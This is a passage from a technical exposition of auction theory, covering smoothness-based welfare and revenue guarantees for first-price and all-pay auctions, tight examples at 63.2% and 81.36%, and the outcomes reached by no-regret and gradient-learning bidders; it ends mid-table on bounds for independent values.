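∫ from r to B of (v − b)·μ/(v − b) db = μ(B − r) = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ))·v − μ·r,

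and against a higher one she earns 0, which again exceeds the right side. The first-price auction is therefore (λ, μ)-smooth with

λ = μ(1 − e^(−1/μ))

for every μ > 0. De Keijzer and colleagues prove a version of this for auctions of identical units.

| μ | Highest possible bid, as a share of value | λ | Guarantee λ/max(1, μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.5% | 0.432 | 43.2% |
| 0.8 | 71.3% | 0.571 | 57.1% |
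| 1 | 63.2% | 0.632 | 63.2% |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | 0.730 | 48.7% |
| 2 | 39.3% | 0.787 | 39.3% |

When μ is small, the bidder bids high, so she often wins but earns little. When μ is large, she bids low and λ approaches 1, but the revenue term grows faster than λ.

The guarantee is largest at μ = 1, where the revenue added at the end of the proof exactly cancels the revenue subtracted in the inequality. For μ ≤ 1, the guarantee is λ, which increases with μ because its derivative, 1 − e^(−1/μ)·(1 + 1/μ), is positive (e^x > 1 + x for every positive x). For μ > 1, the guarantee is λ/μ = 1 − e^(−1/μ), which falls as μ grows.

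This depends on the formula λ/max(1, μ), which differs in other settings. De Keijzer and colleagues choose μ ≈ 0.87 for auctions where all winners pay the same price per unit. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) uses μ ≈ 0.543 for first-price auctions with budgets. An analyst working with a new payment rule should keep μ free until the last step.

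### Finding a deviation for another auction, and what can go wrong

The method that produced the random bid also works for other payment rules. We compute what the deviation earns against a top rival bid of r, add μ·r, find the r that minimizes the total, and change the bid to raise that minimum. In an all-pay auction, for example, every bidder pays her bid whether she wins or loses. Each unit of winning probability is therefore worth v to her rather than v − b, so the density that keeps the total constant is 1/v, and she bids uniformly on [0, v]. She wins with probability (v − r)/v and pays v/2 on average, so her expected utility is v/2 − r, and the all-pay auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth.

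When bids vary, the deviation cannot depend on the price, because a bidder does not know the highest rival bid r when she bids, and the equilibrium condition rules out gains only from bids she could have chosen. If she could always bid just above r, she would earn almost v − r, which would give λ = μ = 1 and a guarantee of 100%. That guarantee fails in the auction with values on [0,1] and [0,2], whose equilibrium achieves about 98% of optimal welfare. When everyone's value is known and every bid is fixed, a bidder can deviate to just above r, and the same argument proves that pure equilibria are efficient. When bids vary, the deviation may still depend on the distribution of the rivals' bids, as Kroll and colleagues allow, because a bidder at equilibrium is already responding to that distribution.

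The sum over bidders assumes that everyone except the bidder with the highest value earns at least 0, which can fail if a deviation can lose money. Suppose ten bidders in an all-pay auction each have a value of 100, and one bids 100 while the rest bid 0. If each bidder in turn switches to the uniform bid while the others keep their original bids, the nine who had bid 0 never win and lose 50 each on average. The tenth faces only zeros and gains 50 on average. The total is −400, but (1/2, 1)-smoothness requires at least 50 − 100 = −50. Roughgarden and colleagues avoid this by giving the uniform bid to one bidder with the highest value and having the others bid 0. In a first-price auction, a losing bid costs nothing, so every bidder can be given the uniform bid and none needs to know whether her value is the highest.

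The factor x*_i(v) keeps us from subtracting the price more than once. If we add up the inequalities u_i ≥ v_i/2 − p(b) for ten bidders without it, we subtract the price ten times. The result is still true, but μ = 10, so the guarantee drops from 50% to 5%. With many items, Syrgkanis subtracts for each bidder only the prices of the items she would receive in the best allocation. No two bidders receive the same item in that allocation, so we subtract each price once.

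Another easy mistake is to combine the definition from one framework with the formula from another. Roughgarden's guarantee for smooth games is λ/(1 + μ), which would give 1/4 instead of 1/2 for the pair (1/2, 1). The two frameworks account for the seller differently. Syrgkanis's version uses the formula for games and treats the seller as a player with only one action, whose utility is the revenue. The revenue is then on the left side of the inequality with the other utilities, so μ is 0 and the guarantee is again 1/2.

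If we treat the seller as a player, the sum of utilities already includes the revenue. Adding it again at the end would give the false bound that welfare is at least the revenue plus half the optimum. If two bidders both value the item at 1 and both bid 1, this bound would put welfare at 1.5 or more, but the item is worth only 1.

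## Extending the bound to randomized, learned and private-information bidding

If bidders know each other's values and every bid is fixed, a bidder can deviate to just above the highest rival bid, and this deviation proves that a first-price auction loses no welfare. When the price varies, the proof needs the random bid from the last section instead.

### Why fixed bids are efficient and random prices break the proof

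Let b be a pure Nash equilibrium with selling price p(b), and let bidder 1 have the highest value. By bidding slightly more than p(b) she would win and earn almost v_1 − p(b), so at equilibrium she already earns at least v_1 − p(b). Everyone else earns at least 0, since a losing bid costs nothing. Therefore

Σ_i u_i(b; v_i) ≥ Opt(v) − p(b),

and adding the price to both sides gives SW(b; v) ≥ Opt(v).

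Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, illustrates this with values of 10, 20 and 30 and bids of 10, 20 and 20, where the tie goes to the third bidder. Her utility of 10 plus the highest rival bid of 20 equals her value of 30. If the tie went to the second bidder, the third would want to bid slightly more than 20, but there is no smallest bid above 20. Hartline therefore also states the result for approximate equilibria: if every bidder gets at least a 1 − ε fraction of the utility her best bid would give her, welfare is at least a 1 − ε fraction of the optimum.

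Now suppose a bidder values the item at 100 and the highest rival bid is either 0 or 80, with equal probability. If she could see that bid first, she would earn 100 or 20, which is 60 on average. Adding the average rival bid of 40 gives her full value, as the proof requires. But she has to choose one bid in advance. Bidding just above 0 earns 50 on average and bidding just above 80 earns 20, so her utility plus the average rival bid is at most 90, and full efficiency no longer follows. (With one item and known values, mixed equilibria are efficient anyway, because correlated ones are, but that takes a different argument.)

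### Mixed and coarse correlated equilibria

Call the random bid of the last section a*_i. A bidder can draw it without knowing anything about the other bids, and for every list of bids b,

Σ_i u_i(a*_i, b_−i; v_i) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·Opt(v) − p(b).

Let D be a coarse correlated equilibrium, so that no bidder gains by committing to a fixed bid. Committing to a*_i amounts to choosing a fixed bid at random, independently of b, so that does not help her either. Averaging over D gives

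Σ_i E[u_i(b; v_i)] ≥ Σ_i E[u_i(a*_i, b_−i; v_i)] ≥ (1 − 1/e)·Opt(v) − E[p(b)].

Adding the expected price to both ends shows that expected welfare is at least 63.2% of the optimum. Mixed and correlated equilibria are special cases, so the bound covers them. Bidding just above p(b) would fail at the first inequality, because that bid changes with b.

To analyse sequential auctions, Syrgkanis and Tardos let a bidder's deviation depend on her own action, so their analysis no longer covers coarse correlated equilibria. A bidder who wants the fifth item may need to bid as usual on the first four and deviate only on the fifth. She can't do that if she must commit to a plan before learning her recommended action.

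### Learning bidders and the cost of regret

Suppose the same bidders, with unchanged values, meet in T rounds, and let b^t be their bids in round t. Bidder i's average regret is the amount per round by which the best fixed bid, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten the bids she made:

ε_i = max over b′ of (1/T)·Σ_t [u_i(b′, b^t_−i; v_i) − u_i(b^t; v_i)].

Her average utility is then at least what a*_i would have earned her, minus ε_i. Summing over bidders, using the inequality for a*_i in each round and adding the average price gives

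(1/T)·Σ_t SW(b^t; v) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·Opt(v) − Σ_i ε_i.

If optimal welfare is 1 per round and each bidder's average regret is 0.02, the guarantee falls from 0.632 to 0.592 with two bidders and to 0.432 with ten.

If nobody bids above her value, every bidder earns at least 0 in every round, so the proof needs the regret condition only for the bidder with the highest value. Her regret of 0.02 is the only one to subtract, so the guarantee is 0.612 for any number of bidders.

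One can also measure mistakes as a share of utility. Hartline and colleagues prove that if each bidder earns at least 90% of what her best fixed bid would earn, the guarantee is 90% of the usual one, or about 57%, for any number of bidders.

Several simple algorithms drive a bidder's average regret to zero over many rounds, whatever her rivals do. Roughgarden and colleagues name regret matching and multiplicative weight updates, which makes a bid more likely the better it would have done in past rounds. Versions of these algorithms work even if a bidder sees only her own payoff after each round. If all bidders use such algorithms, average welfare ends up at 63.2% of the optimum or more, even if the bids never converge. The proof assumes that each bidder's value stays fixed, but later work extended it to values redrawn in every round.

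Regret compares a bidder's past results with what a fixed bid would have earned against the same rival bids. A bidder with no regret may still have missed a strategy that would have led her rivals to bid less, but the welfare bound holds either way.

### Private values, including correlated ones

When bidders know only their own values, a deviation is useful only if a bidder can carry it out using what she knows. The random bid in a first-price auction meets this condition because its density depends only on v_i, so the last section's bound of 63.2% holds at Bayes-Nash equilibria.

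That proof does not assume that values are independent. If a bidder with a high value can infer that her rivals probably have high values too, that inference enters both sides of the equilibrium condition. The only equilibrium property the proof uses is that no bidder can gain, given her value, by switching to a fixed bid, so mediators and leaked information do not weaken the bound. An example in the next section shows that the bound can't be improved for correlated values.

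The all-pay auction fails the test because its proof assigns the uniform bid only to the highest-value bidder, and no bidder knows whether she has the highest value. If values are independent, each bidder can draw imaginary values for her rivals from their distributions and bid as if they were real. The proof then requires her rivals' bids to have the same distribution whatever her own value is, which fails when values are correlated. According to Roughgarden and colleagues, some auctions that are smooth with constant λ and μ lose almost all welfare under correlated values as the numbers of players and items grow.

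The less a deviation depends on, the more the bound covers:

| The deviation may depend on | Example | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| All values and all bids | Bidding just above the price | Pure equilibria with known values |
| All values and the bidder's own action | Auctions held in sequence | Correlated equilibria; Bayes-Nash equilibria with independent values |
| All values | All-pay auction | The same, plus coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret learning |
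| The bidder's own value | First-price auction for one item | All of these, plus Bayes-Nash equilibria with correlated values |

### Separating competition from uncertainty

A smoothness proof gives a single efficiency bound, which does not show whether the loss comes from the auction's rules or from the bidders' ignorance. Hartline and colleagues split the bound into two factors. Their analysis applies to auctions in which each bidder has a single value for being served and the winners pay their bids. Bidder i's threshold, t_i(b_−i), is the lowest bid that would win against the others' bids, b_−i.

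The competitive efficiency κ of an auction is the largest number such that, for every list of bids b and every feasible allocation y,

Rev(b) ≥ κ·Σ_i t_i(b_−i)·y_i.

The constant κ measures how much of the competition bidders face becomes revenue for the seller. With bids of 5, 10 and 15 in a first-price auction, the thresholds are 15, 15 and 10. Revenue is 15, and the winner's threshold is at most 15 under any allocation of the single item. In general, no threshold exceeds the highest bid, which is the revenue, so κ = 1.

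The individual efficiency η concerns one bidder's choice of bid. It is the largest number such that a bidder who makes her best bid always has

u_i + E[t_i] ≥ η·v_i.

Either she does well, or winning is expensive. If she faces a fixed threshold, η = 1 by the argument for pure equilibria.

For known values, the two factors combine as follows. Add up the last inequality over the bidders who win in the best allocation, and note that the others earn at least 0. By the definition of κ, the thresholds of these winners add up to at most 1/κ times the revenue, so

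Σ_i u_i + Rev/κ ≥ η·Opt(v).

Since κ ≤ 1, the left side is at most welfare divided by κ, so welfare is at least κη times the optimum. In smoothness terms, η corresponds to λ and 1/κ to μ.

**How much uncertainty costs.** Hartline and colleagues find η under uncertainty without naming a deviation. Let W(r) be the probability that a bid of r wins. A bidder with value v who makes her best bid earns u ≥ (v − r)·W(r) for every r, so W(r) is at most u/(v − r). This limits how often the threshold can be low, and its expected value is at least

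∫ from 0 to v − u of (1 − u/(v − r)) dr = v − u − u·ln(v/u).

Hence u + E[t] ≥ v − u·ln(v/u). The subtracted term is largest at u = v/e, where it equals v/e, so η = 1 − 1/e. The bound is higher when u is far from v/e. The sum is at least 77% of the bidder's value if she earns 10% of it, and at least 90.5% if she earns 90%. The constant cannot be improved for a single bidder's problem. With a value of 1 and W(r) = 1/(e(1 − r)) for r up to 1 − 1/e, every bid in that range earns 0.368 and the average threshold is 0.264, which add up to 0.632, or 1 − 1/e.

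In an all-pay auction a bidder pays r whether or not she wins, so u ≥ v·W(r) − r. The same calculation gives

u + E[t] ≥ v/2 + u²/(2v),

which is at least half her value, so η = 1/2.

With private values, a bidder may win in the best allocation only with some probability z. Hartline and colleagues then require her utility plus the cost of the cheapest share z of winning chances to be at least η·v·z, where v is her value. Auctions in which only winners pay their bids still satisfy this with η = 1 − 1/e, but all-pay auctions don't satisfy it for any positive constant η. For example, if a bidder with value 1 wins an all-pay auction with probability equal to her bid, she earns 0, and the cheapest 10% of winning chances cost only 0.005. The bound of 1/2 therefore requires independent values.

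Because η is at least 1 − 1/e whenever winners pay their bids, the efficiency bounds for such auctions differ mainly through κ, which depends on the auction's rules. Hartline's example has 100 items. Each of 100 small bidders wants a different item, and each of two large bidders wants the whole set. Every bidder values what she wants at 1. The auctioneer picks the compatible set of bids with the highest total. Suppose both large bidders bid 1 and the small ones bid 0. One large bidder wins, and welfare is 1 when it could have been 100. Nobody gains by deviating, because a small bidder acting alone would have to bid at least 1 to win.

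Bidders have complete information here, so η = 1 and κ = 1/100 accounts for the whole loss. The large winner's price reflects competition from the other large bidder but not the value lost by the 100 small bidders she displaces, which is an unpriced externality. The small bidders could win if each bid slightly more than 0.01, but they would all have to do so together.

The auctioneer can reduce the problem by dividing each bid by the square root of the number of items it covers, then accepting bids from highest to lowest result as long as they fit. A large bid of 1 then ranks at 0.1, so any small bidder can win by bidding 0.11, and the bad equilibrium disappears. With m items, κ is at least 1/√m under this rule, which is 1/10 here.

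For κ = 1/10, multiplying κ by 1 − 1/e gives a guarantee of 6.3%, but when κ is small this product overstates the loss from uncertainty. A bidder can draw her deviation with density κ/(v − b) instead of 1/(v − b). By the calculation in the last section, this deviation earns at least κ(1 − e^(−1/κ))·v − κ·t against a threshold of t. Over the winners in the best allocation, the κ·t terms sum to at most the revenue, so the guarantee is κ(1 − e^(−1/κ)). For κ = 1 this is the familiar 63.2%. For κ = 1/10 it is almost exactly 10%, compared with about 9.5% from Syrgkanis and Tardos's bound for auctions of this type.

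### A revenue guarantee with minimum prices

The same two factors yield a bound on revenue, by way of a formula that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1981. If bidder i draws her value from a distribution F_i with density f_i, her virtual value is

φ_i(v) = v − (1 − F_i(v))/f_i(v).

With independent values, a bidder's expected payment at equilibrium equals the expectation of her virtual value φ_i(v_i), counted only when she wins. The monopoly reserve is the value at which φ_i reaches 0, which is also the price the seller would post if bidder i were the only customer. The reserve is 1/2 for values uniform on [0,1], where φ(v) = 2v − 1, and 1 for values uniform on [0,2].

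The revenue guarantee of Hartline and colleagues for the first-price auction, (1 − 1/e)/2 or about 32% of the best achievable, comes from setting each bidder's minimum price at her monopoly reserve. Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2019), in *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue*, state it as a factor of 2e/(e − 1), or about 3.16. The proof replaces utility with virtual value:

(virtual value of the winners) + (thresholds above the reserves) ≥ (1 − 1/e)·(optimal revenue).

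The winners' virtual value equals the auction's revenue on average, and because κ = 1, the thresholds add up to at most the revenue. Revenue therefore appears twice on the left side, so the guarantee is half the one for welfare.

Besides independent values, the result requires each distribution to be regular, meaning that it has no point masses and that φ_i never falls as the value rises. Bidders must make best responses, and each must bid at or above her reserve exactly when her value is at or above it. Given a bidder's value, her bid must reveal nothing more about her rivals' values. A mediator who only sends recommendations, without learning anyone's value, is still allowed.

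The true worst case is between 32% and 50%. In Hartline and colleagues' worst example, one bidder's value is always 1 and the other's exceeds x with probability 1/x, for every x ≥ 1. Both reserves are 1 (after a tiny change to the second distribution), both bidders bid 1, and revenue is 1. The seller could instead offer the item to the second bidder at a high price H and, if she refused, sell it to the first for 1. This earns H·(1/H) + (1 − 1/H) = 2 − 1/H in expectation, which approaches 2 as H grows.

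Competition can replace the reserve prices. The 2019 paper shows that if every bidder faces at least one rival with the same value distribution, a first-price auction without reserves earns at least 21% of the optimal revenue, and an all-pay auction earns at least 17%.

### Why low competitive efficiency limits every proof

High competitive efficiency is enough for a good welfare guarantee, and Dütting and Kesselheim (2015) prove in *Algorithms against anarchy* that smoothness proofs of such a guarantee need it. They study auctions in which each bidder has a single value for winning, and assign each rule for choosing winners a number called its permeability, which is essentially the reciprocal of κ. Permeability gives matching upper and lower bounds on the price of anarchy that smoothness can prove for the rule. *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy* (2016) uses the step from smoothness to a bound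 on permeability to turn smooth auctions into posted prices.

Hartline and colleagues explain the idea with a construction that turns low competitive efficiency into an inefficient equilibrium. It starts with bids b and an alternative allocation y for which the revenue is only κ times the sum of the thresholds. Each winner under b gets a twin who wants the same thing, and both value it at the winner's bid and bid that amount. Each bidder who wins under y but not under b gets a value equal to her threshold and keeps her old bid. Everyone else has a value of 0 and bids 0. A winner can't lower her bid without losing to her twin, and a loser can't win without paying at least her value, so with suitable tie-breaking this is an equilibrium. Its welfare equals the revenue under b, while y would achieve at least 1/κ times as much.

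This equilibrium is pure and everyone's value is known, so no proof can guarantee more than κ for an auction that may include such twins. For small κ, the guarantee of κ(1 − e^(−1/κ)) is close to this limit.

An auctioneer who cares about the worst case should therefore choose the rule for picking winners with κ in mind, even if another rule would do better with honest bids. Dütting and Kesselheim show that when each bidder wants one particular bundle, accepting bids greedily, as in the square-root rule, is optimal by this standard, even among rules that would take too long to compute. But when bidders want time slots on a shared resource and overlapping requests can't both win, a randomized rule that is not greedy beats every deterministic rule.

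## Testing whether the bound is tight when values are known

The smoothness proof guarantees 63.2% of optimal welfare in a first-price auction, but a better proof might guarantee more. To rule that out, we need to find an equilibrium that achieves only 63.2%. The search is easier if we look at the distribution of the winning price instead of the individual bids, as Feldman and colleagues do.

### What equilibrium implies about the price

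Suppose everyone knows all the values, and Alice values the item at 1. Let α be her expected utility in a coarse correlated equilibrium, and let F(x) be the probability that the winning price is at most x. Alice cannot gain by committing to a fixed bid x, which limits how often her threshold can be low, as in the last section. The price is never below her threshold, so (ignoring ties)

F(x) ≤ α/(1 − x).

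Low prices therefore cannot be too common. If Alice earns 0.2 on average, the price can be 0.5 or less at most 40% of the time, since otherwise she would earn more by always bidding just above 0.5.

The six-price equilibrium from the section on equilibria and beliefs, with values 1 and 2, comes close to this limit everywhere. Alice earns 0.038 in that equilibrium.

| Price x | Probability that the price is at most x | Limit 0.038/(1 − x) | Alice's profit from always bidding just above x |
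|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3.8% | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 4.2% | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 7.6% | 0.035 |
| 0.8 | 18% | 19% | 0.036 |
| 0.9 | 37% | 38% | 0.037 |
| 1 | 100% | none | 0 |

Let the highest value be 1. By the same integral as in the last section, the expected price is at least 1 − α + α·ln α. Welfare is the price plus everyone's utility. Alice earns α and everyone else earns at least 0, so welfare is at least 1 + α·ln α. This bound is smallest at α = 1/e, where it equals 1 − 1/e.

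This is the 63.2% bound again, and we can see from the argument how to build an example that matches it. In that example, Alice has to earn exactly 1/e, the price distribution has to meet the limit at every price, and the other bidders have to earn nothing.

### An equilibrium that achieves only 63%

Give the second bidder, Bob, a value of 0. A mediator draws a price x from the distribution that gave a single bidder's worst case in the last section,

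F(x) = (1/e)/(1 − x) for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 − 1/e

and tells both bidders to bid x. The price is exactly 0 with probability 1/e, or 36.8%, and otherwise lies somewhere between 0 and 0.632. Bob wins the tie when the price is 0, and Alice wins it at every positive price.

At positive prices F has density (1/e)/(1 − x)², so Alice's expected utility is

∫ from 0 to 1 − 1/e of (1 − x)·(1/e)/(1 − x)² dx = (1/e)·ln e = 1/e.

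No fixed bid would earn her more:

| Alice's fixed bid | Chance of winning | Profit if she wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 36.8% | 1 | 0.368 |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 0.8 | 0.368 |
| 0.4 | 61.3% | 0.6 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 | 92.0% | 0.4 | 0.368 |
| 0.632 | 100% | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.3 | 0.300 |

Bob wins only when the item is free, so he earns 0. A fixed positive bid would make him pay for something he does not want. Neither bidder can gain by committing to a fixed bid, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Alice gets the item 63.2% of the time, so welfare is 1 − 1/e, while the optimum is 1. Alice's expected utility is 0.368 and the seller's expected revenue is 0.264.

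The example does not depend on its contrived-looking tie-breaking rule. The mediator can raise the intended winner's bid by a tiny amount, and the result is an approximate equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule. Feldman and colleagues credit the discovery that a coarse equilibrium can be this inefficient to Syrgkanis's 2014 doctoral thesis.

### Why no other deviation improves the constant

The same distribution shows why no cleverer alternative bid can raise the constant in the smoothness proof. Suppose some deviation, random or not, earns Alice at least λ − r against every highest rival bid r. Now draw r from F. As the table shows, no bid earns more than 1/e on average against this distribution, so no random mixture of bids does either. The average of r is 1 − 2/e. Therefore

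1/e ≥ λ − (1 − 2/e), which means λ ≤ 1 − 1/e.

Changing μ does not raise the guarantee above 1 − 1/e. If the deviation earns at least λ − μr, the same step gives λ ≤ 1/e + μ(1 − 2/e). For μ ≤ 1 the guarantee is λ, which is then at most 1 − 1/e. For μ > 1 the guarantee is λ/μ, which is at most 1/(eμ) + 1 − 2/e and therefore less than 1 − 1/e.

In a game where one player picks Alice's bid to maximize her utility plus r and an opponent picks r to minimize that sum, the random bid with density 1/(1 − b) guarantees the first player 1 − 1/e whatever r is. If the opponent draws r from F, the first player gets at most 1 − 1/e whatever the bid, so neither can guarantee a better result.

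Letting the deviation depend on Alice's own current bid doesn't help either. The smoothness inequality has to hold for every list of bids, including those in which Alice bids 0 whatever Bob does, and then she can learn nothing about r from her own bid. Smoothness therefore cannot prove an efficiency bound above 63.2% even for correlated equilibria, which are in fact fully efficient.

### Correlated equilibria are fully efficient

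The 63% example is not a correlated equilibrium, because the mediator sometimes tells Alice to bid 0, and she could then take the item for a penny.

Feldman and colleagues prove that every correlated equilibrium is efficient. They first show that the price never falls below the second-highest value, v_2. Suppose it did, and let p* be the bottom of the range of possible prices. For a price p slightly above p*, let δ be the probability that the item sells for less than p. At least one of the two bidders with the highest values wins at a price below p with probability at most δ/2. Suppose she bids just above p whenever the mediator recommends a bid of p or less, and obeys otherwise.

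She now wins all the cheap sales, which raises her winning probability by at least δ/2, and each additional win earns her a profit of about v_2 − p or more. On the cheap sales she was already winning, she pays at most about p − p* more. With v_2 = 1, p* = 0.50 and p = 0.51, she gains at least 0.49·δ/2 and loses at most 0.01·δ/2. She would therefore deviate, so this is not an equilibrium.

The second step is to show that a highest-value bidder always wins. A bidder with less than the highest value would lose money at any price above v_2, so she could only win at exactly v_2. But the bidder with the highest value would then rather bid slightly more than v_2 and win those sales too. Every correlated equilibrium therefore produces the same outcomes as some mixture of pure equilibria, in which a highest-value bidder wins at a price between v_2 and v_1. This holds even if some bidders bid above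 their values.

### Coarse equilibria without overbidding

The 63% example also requires Bob to bid as much as 0.632 for an item that is worthless to him. He never pays, because Alice wins those ties, but the strategy is odd because bidding 0 could never do worse. Feldman and colleagues show that if nobody bids above her value, every coarse equilibrium achieves at least 81.36% of optimal welfare.

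Let Alice's value be 1 and Bob's, the second-highest, be v. Alice can now win for certain by bidding just above v, so α ≥ 1 − v. Her utility can therefore be low only if v is high, in which case little welfare is lost by giving Bob the item. Bob's incentives also limit the price distribution. If his utility is β, then F(x) ≤ β/(v − x), so at each price F can be no higher than the lower of Alice's limit and Bob's.

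When β ≥ vα, Alice's limit is always the lower one, so welfare is at least 1 + β + α·ln α. Since β ≥ vα ≥ (1 − α)α, this is at least 1 + α(1 − α) + α·ln α, which has a minimum of about 0.838.

When β < vα, Bob's limit is lower at low prices and Alice's at high ones. Integrating over both ranges gives

welfare ≥ 1 + β + α·ln((α − β)/(1 − v)) + β·ln(β(1 − v)/(v(α − β))).

The right side rises with v, so the worst case has the smallest v allowed, which is 1 − α. Minimizing over β then gives β = α(1 − α)/(1 + (e − 1)α), and what remains is

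1 + α·ln(eα/(1 + (e − 1)α)).

Its minimum is 0.8136, at α ≈ 0.274.

The bound is tight because an equilibrium with these numbers exists. Bob's value is about 0.726, and the two bidders always bid the same price as each other, which varies between 0 and 0.726. Alice wins about 32% of the time. She earns 0.274, Bob earns 0.135 and the seller receives 0.404. Alice would earn more than 0.274 if she won the cheapest 32% of sales and less if she won the most expensive 32%, so she earns exactly 0.274 if she wins over some range of prices in between.

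### How low revenue can fall

The coarse equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which the seller receives only 26% of the value, uses the distribution F again. Two bidders with value 1 bid the same price, drawn from F, and each wins half of the time. Each earns 1/e on average, and no fixed bid would earn more. The seller receives the remaining 1 − 2/e. Feldman and colleagues prove that revenue never falls below this share of the second-highest value, for any number of bidders and whether or not they overbid.

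More competition quickly removes the problem. With n bidders who all value the item at 1, suppose that their average utility is α. At least one of them earns no more than α, so the limit on the price distribution gives an expected price of at least 1 − α + α·ln α. The expected price is also 1 − nα, because the bidders and the seller share a total of 1. Combining the two gives α ≤ 1/e^(n−1), and revenue is at least

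1 − n/e^(n−1).

This is 26% for two bidders, 59% for three, 80% for four and 91% for five, and each bound is tight. Revenue also approaches the second-highest value when the highest value is far above it.

### Private values that are correlated

If bidders know only their own values, and those values may be correlated, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium can be as inefficient as the worst coarse equilibrium, even without a mediator. Suppose Alice's value is always 1, and two other bidders, the twins, share a value r drawn from the distribution F above. The twins know r, but Alice does not.

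The twins bid r. Neither can do better, because a lower bid loses to the other twin and a higher one loses money. Alice faces a highest rival bid with distribution F, so every bid from 0 to 0.632 earns her the same 1/e. Suppose she bids 0 and wins ties at 0. Then she wins only when the twins' value is 0, which happens with probability 1/e, and otherwise a twin wins an item worth r to her. Expected welfare is

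(1/e)·1 + E[r] = 1/e + (1 − 2/e) = 1 − 1/e,

against an optimum of 1. The smoothness bound is therefore exact for correlated values.

Alice is indifferent between 0 and many higher bids, some of which would be efficient, but a tiny change to F makes 0 her only best bid. Nobody in the example bids above her value, so a ban on overbidding, which raises the guarantee to 81% when values are known, would not raise it here. The whole loss comes from Alice not knowing r, because if she knew it, she would bid just above it and always win.

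The example depends on the twins having the same value, which makes them bid their full value. With independent values they would shade their bids, and the worst-case efficiency rises to 86%.

### Where learning bidders end up

The 63% and 81% examples matter for advertising auctions only if bidding software reaches them, and the no-regret property alone does not prevent this. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, note that for every coarse correlated equilibrium, some no-regret algorithms converge to it. Two programs can follow a script that reproduces the equilibrium, and each can switch to a standard learning algorithm if the other departs from the script. In their small example, two bidders with value 1 always bid the same amount, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each a quarter of the time. Neither bidder could do better with a fixed bid, and the seller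 receives only about 46% of the value.

Standard algorithms do not follow such a script. Many, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose a bid whose average past payoff is clearly lower than another's. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based bidders with fixed values settle into any stable pattern of bids, the one with the higher value almost always wins and pays about the other's value. With values of 1 and 0.5 and bids in steps of 0.01, the higher-value bidder fails to outbid her rival at most about 4% of the time.

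Mean-based learners abandon a bid if another does at least as well against every bid the rival actually makes and better against some. In the 63% and 81% examples, both bidders have the same lowest bid, 0. Raising it by one step wins whenever the rival bids 0 and costs nothing otherwise, so a mean-based learner stops bidding 0, which breaks the equilibrium. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to auctions with a minimum price, where the winning bid converges to the larger of that price and the second-highest value.

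In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations, multiplicative-weights bidders did converge to the second-highest value, both with values of 1 and 0.5 and, very slowly, with two values of 1. Their theorem, however, assumes that the bids settle down. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, studied when they do, for bidders with fixed whole-number values who bid in whole numbers. The answer turns on how many bidders share the highest value v:

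- With three or more, all of them end up bidding v − 1.
- With two, they end up both bidding v − 1 or both bidding v − 2 in almost every round.
- With only one, the bids may never settle.

The convergence proofs eliminate bids from the bottom up. Once bidders learn that bidding 1 is better than bidding 0, nobody bids 0, so bidding 2 becomes better than bidding 1, and so on. In one experiment, two bidders with value 4 used a rule that usually picks the best bid so far and occasionally a random one. In 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each, they settled on 2 in 868 runs and on 3 in the other 132. With multiplicative weights, they settled on 3 every time.

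These results are less reassuring about welfare than they look. If two or more bidders share the highest value, welfare is the same whichever of them wins, so convergence mainly protects revenue. Welfare is at risk when one bidder alone has the highest value, which is also when convergence can fail. Deng and colleagues ran the same two algorithms for 20,000 rounds with values of 8 and 6. Under the rule with occasional random bids, the stronger bidder kept switching between 5 and 6 and the weaker one between 3 and 5. When both bid 5, the weaker bidder won half of the time. Even if both bid 5 in every round, average welfare would be 7 out of a possible 8, well above the 63% bound. With multiplicative weights, the stronger bidder seemed to settle on 6, and only the weaker one's losing bids kept changing.

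Gradient ascent, another common learning method, is not mean-based. It shifts probability step by step towards bids that do well now, so a short run of good results can make it adopt a bid with a poor long-term average. In *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) show that such learners still satisfy more conditions than coarse equilibrium requires. For example, a bidder cannot gain on average by replacing every bid in some set with a random bid from outside it. With known values, evenly spaced bids and at least three bidders sharing the highest value, only pure Nash outcomes satisfy all these conditions. With two such bidders, the result depends on the permitted bids. On a grid with 50 equal steps, the worst case Ahunbay and Bichler computed was far from the Nash equilibrium. When they made the steps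 finer at low bids, both bidders had to bid close to their value.

Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, extend these conditions to private values, with two bidders whose values come independently from the same distribution. The Bayes-Nash equilibrium is then unique and efficient. According to their account of *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024), coarse equilibria coincide with it if the cumulative distribution is strictly concave, which means that lower values are more likely than higher ones. Otherwise, coarse equilibria can stay far from it however fine the grid. Bürgermeister and colleagues studied a distribution that is not strictly concave, in which a value is at most v with probability v² and the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of a bidder's value. They computed how far from this equilibrium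 gradient learners could end up. On a grid with ξ steps, the average squared distance was roughly 1/(10ξ), or a typical gap of about 0.07 with 20 steps.

This evidence is numerical because the computations became too heavy beyond about 30 steps. The convergence theorem also assumes that learners know their exact expected payoffs. The possible outcomes narrowed slowly when the bidders nearly knew each other's values, as in the 63% and 81% examples. Bürgermeister and colleagues did not study bidders whose values come from different distributions, where even the Bayes-Nash equilibrium can be inefficient.

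## Finding the exact bound for first-price auctions with independent values

The examples that achieve only 63.2% of optimal welfare need a mediator or correlated values. When bidders draw their values independently and play a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the first-price auction does much better, though theorists took ten years to find the exact bound.

| Year | Source | Share of optimal welfare at the worst equilibrium |
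|---|---|---|
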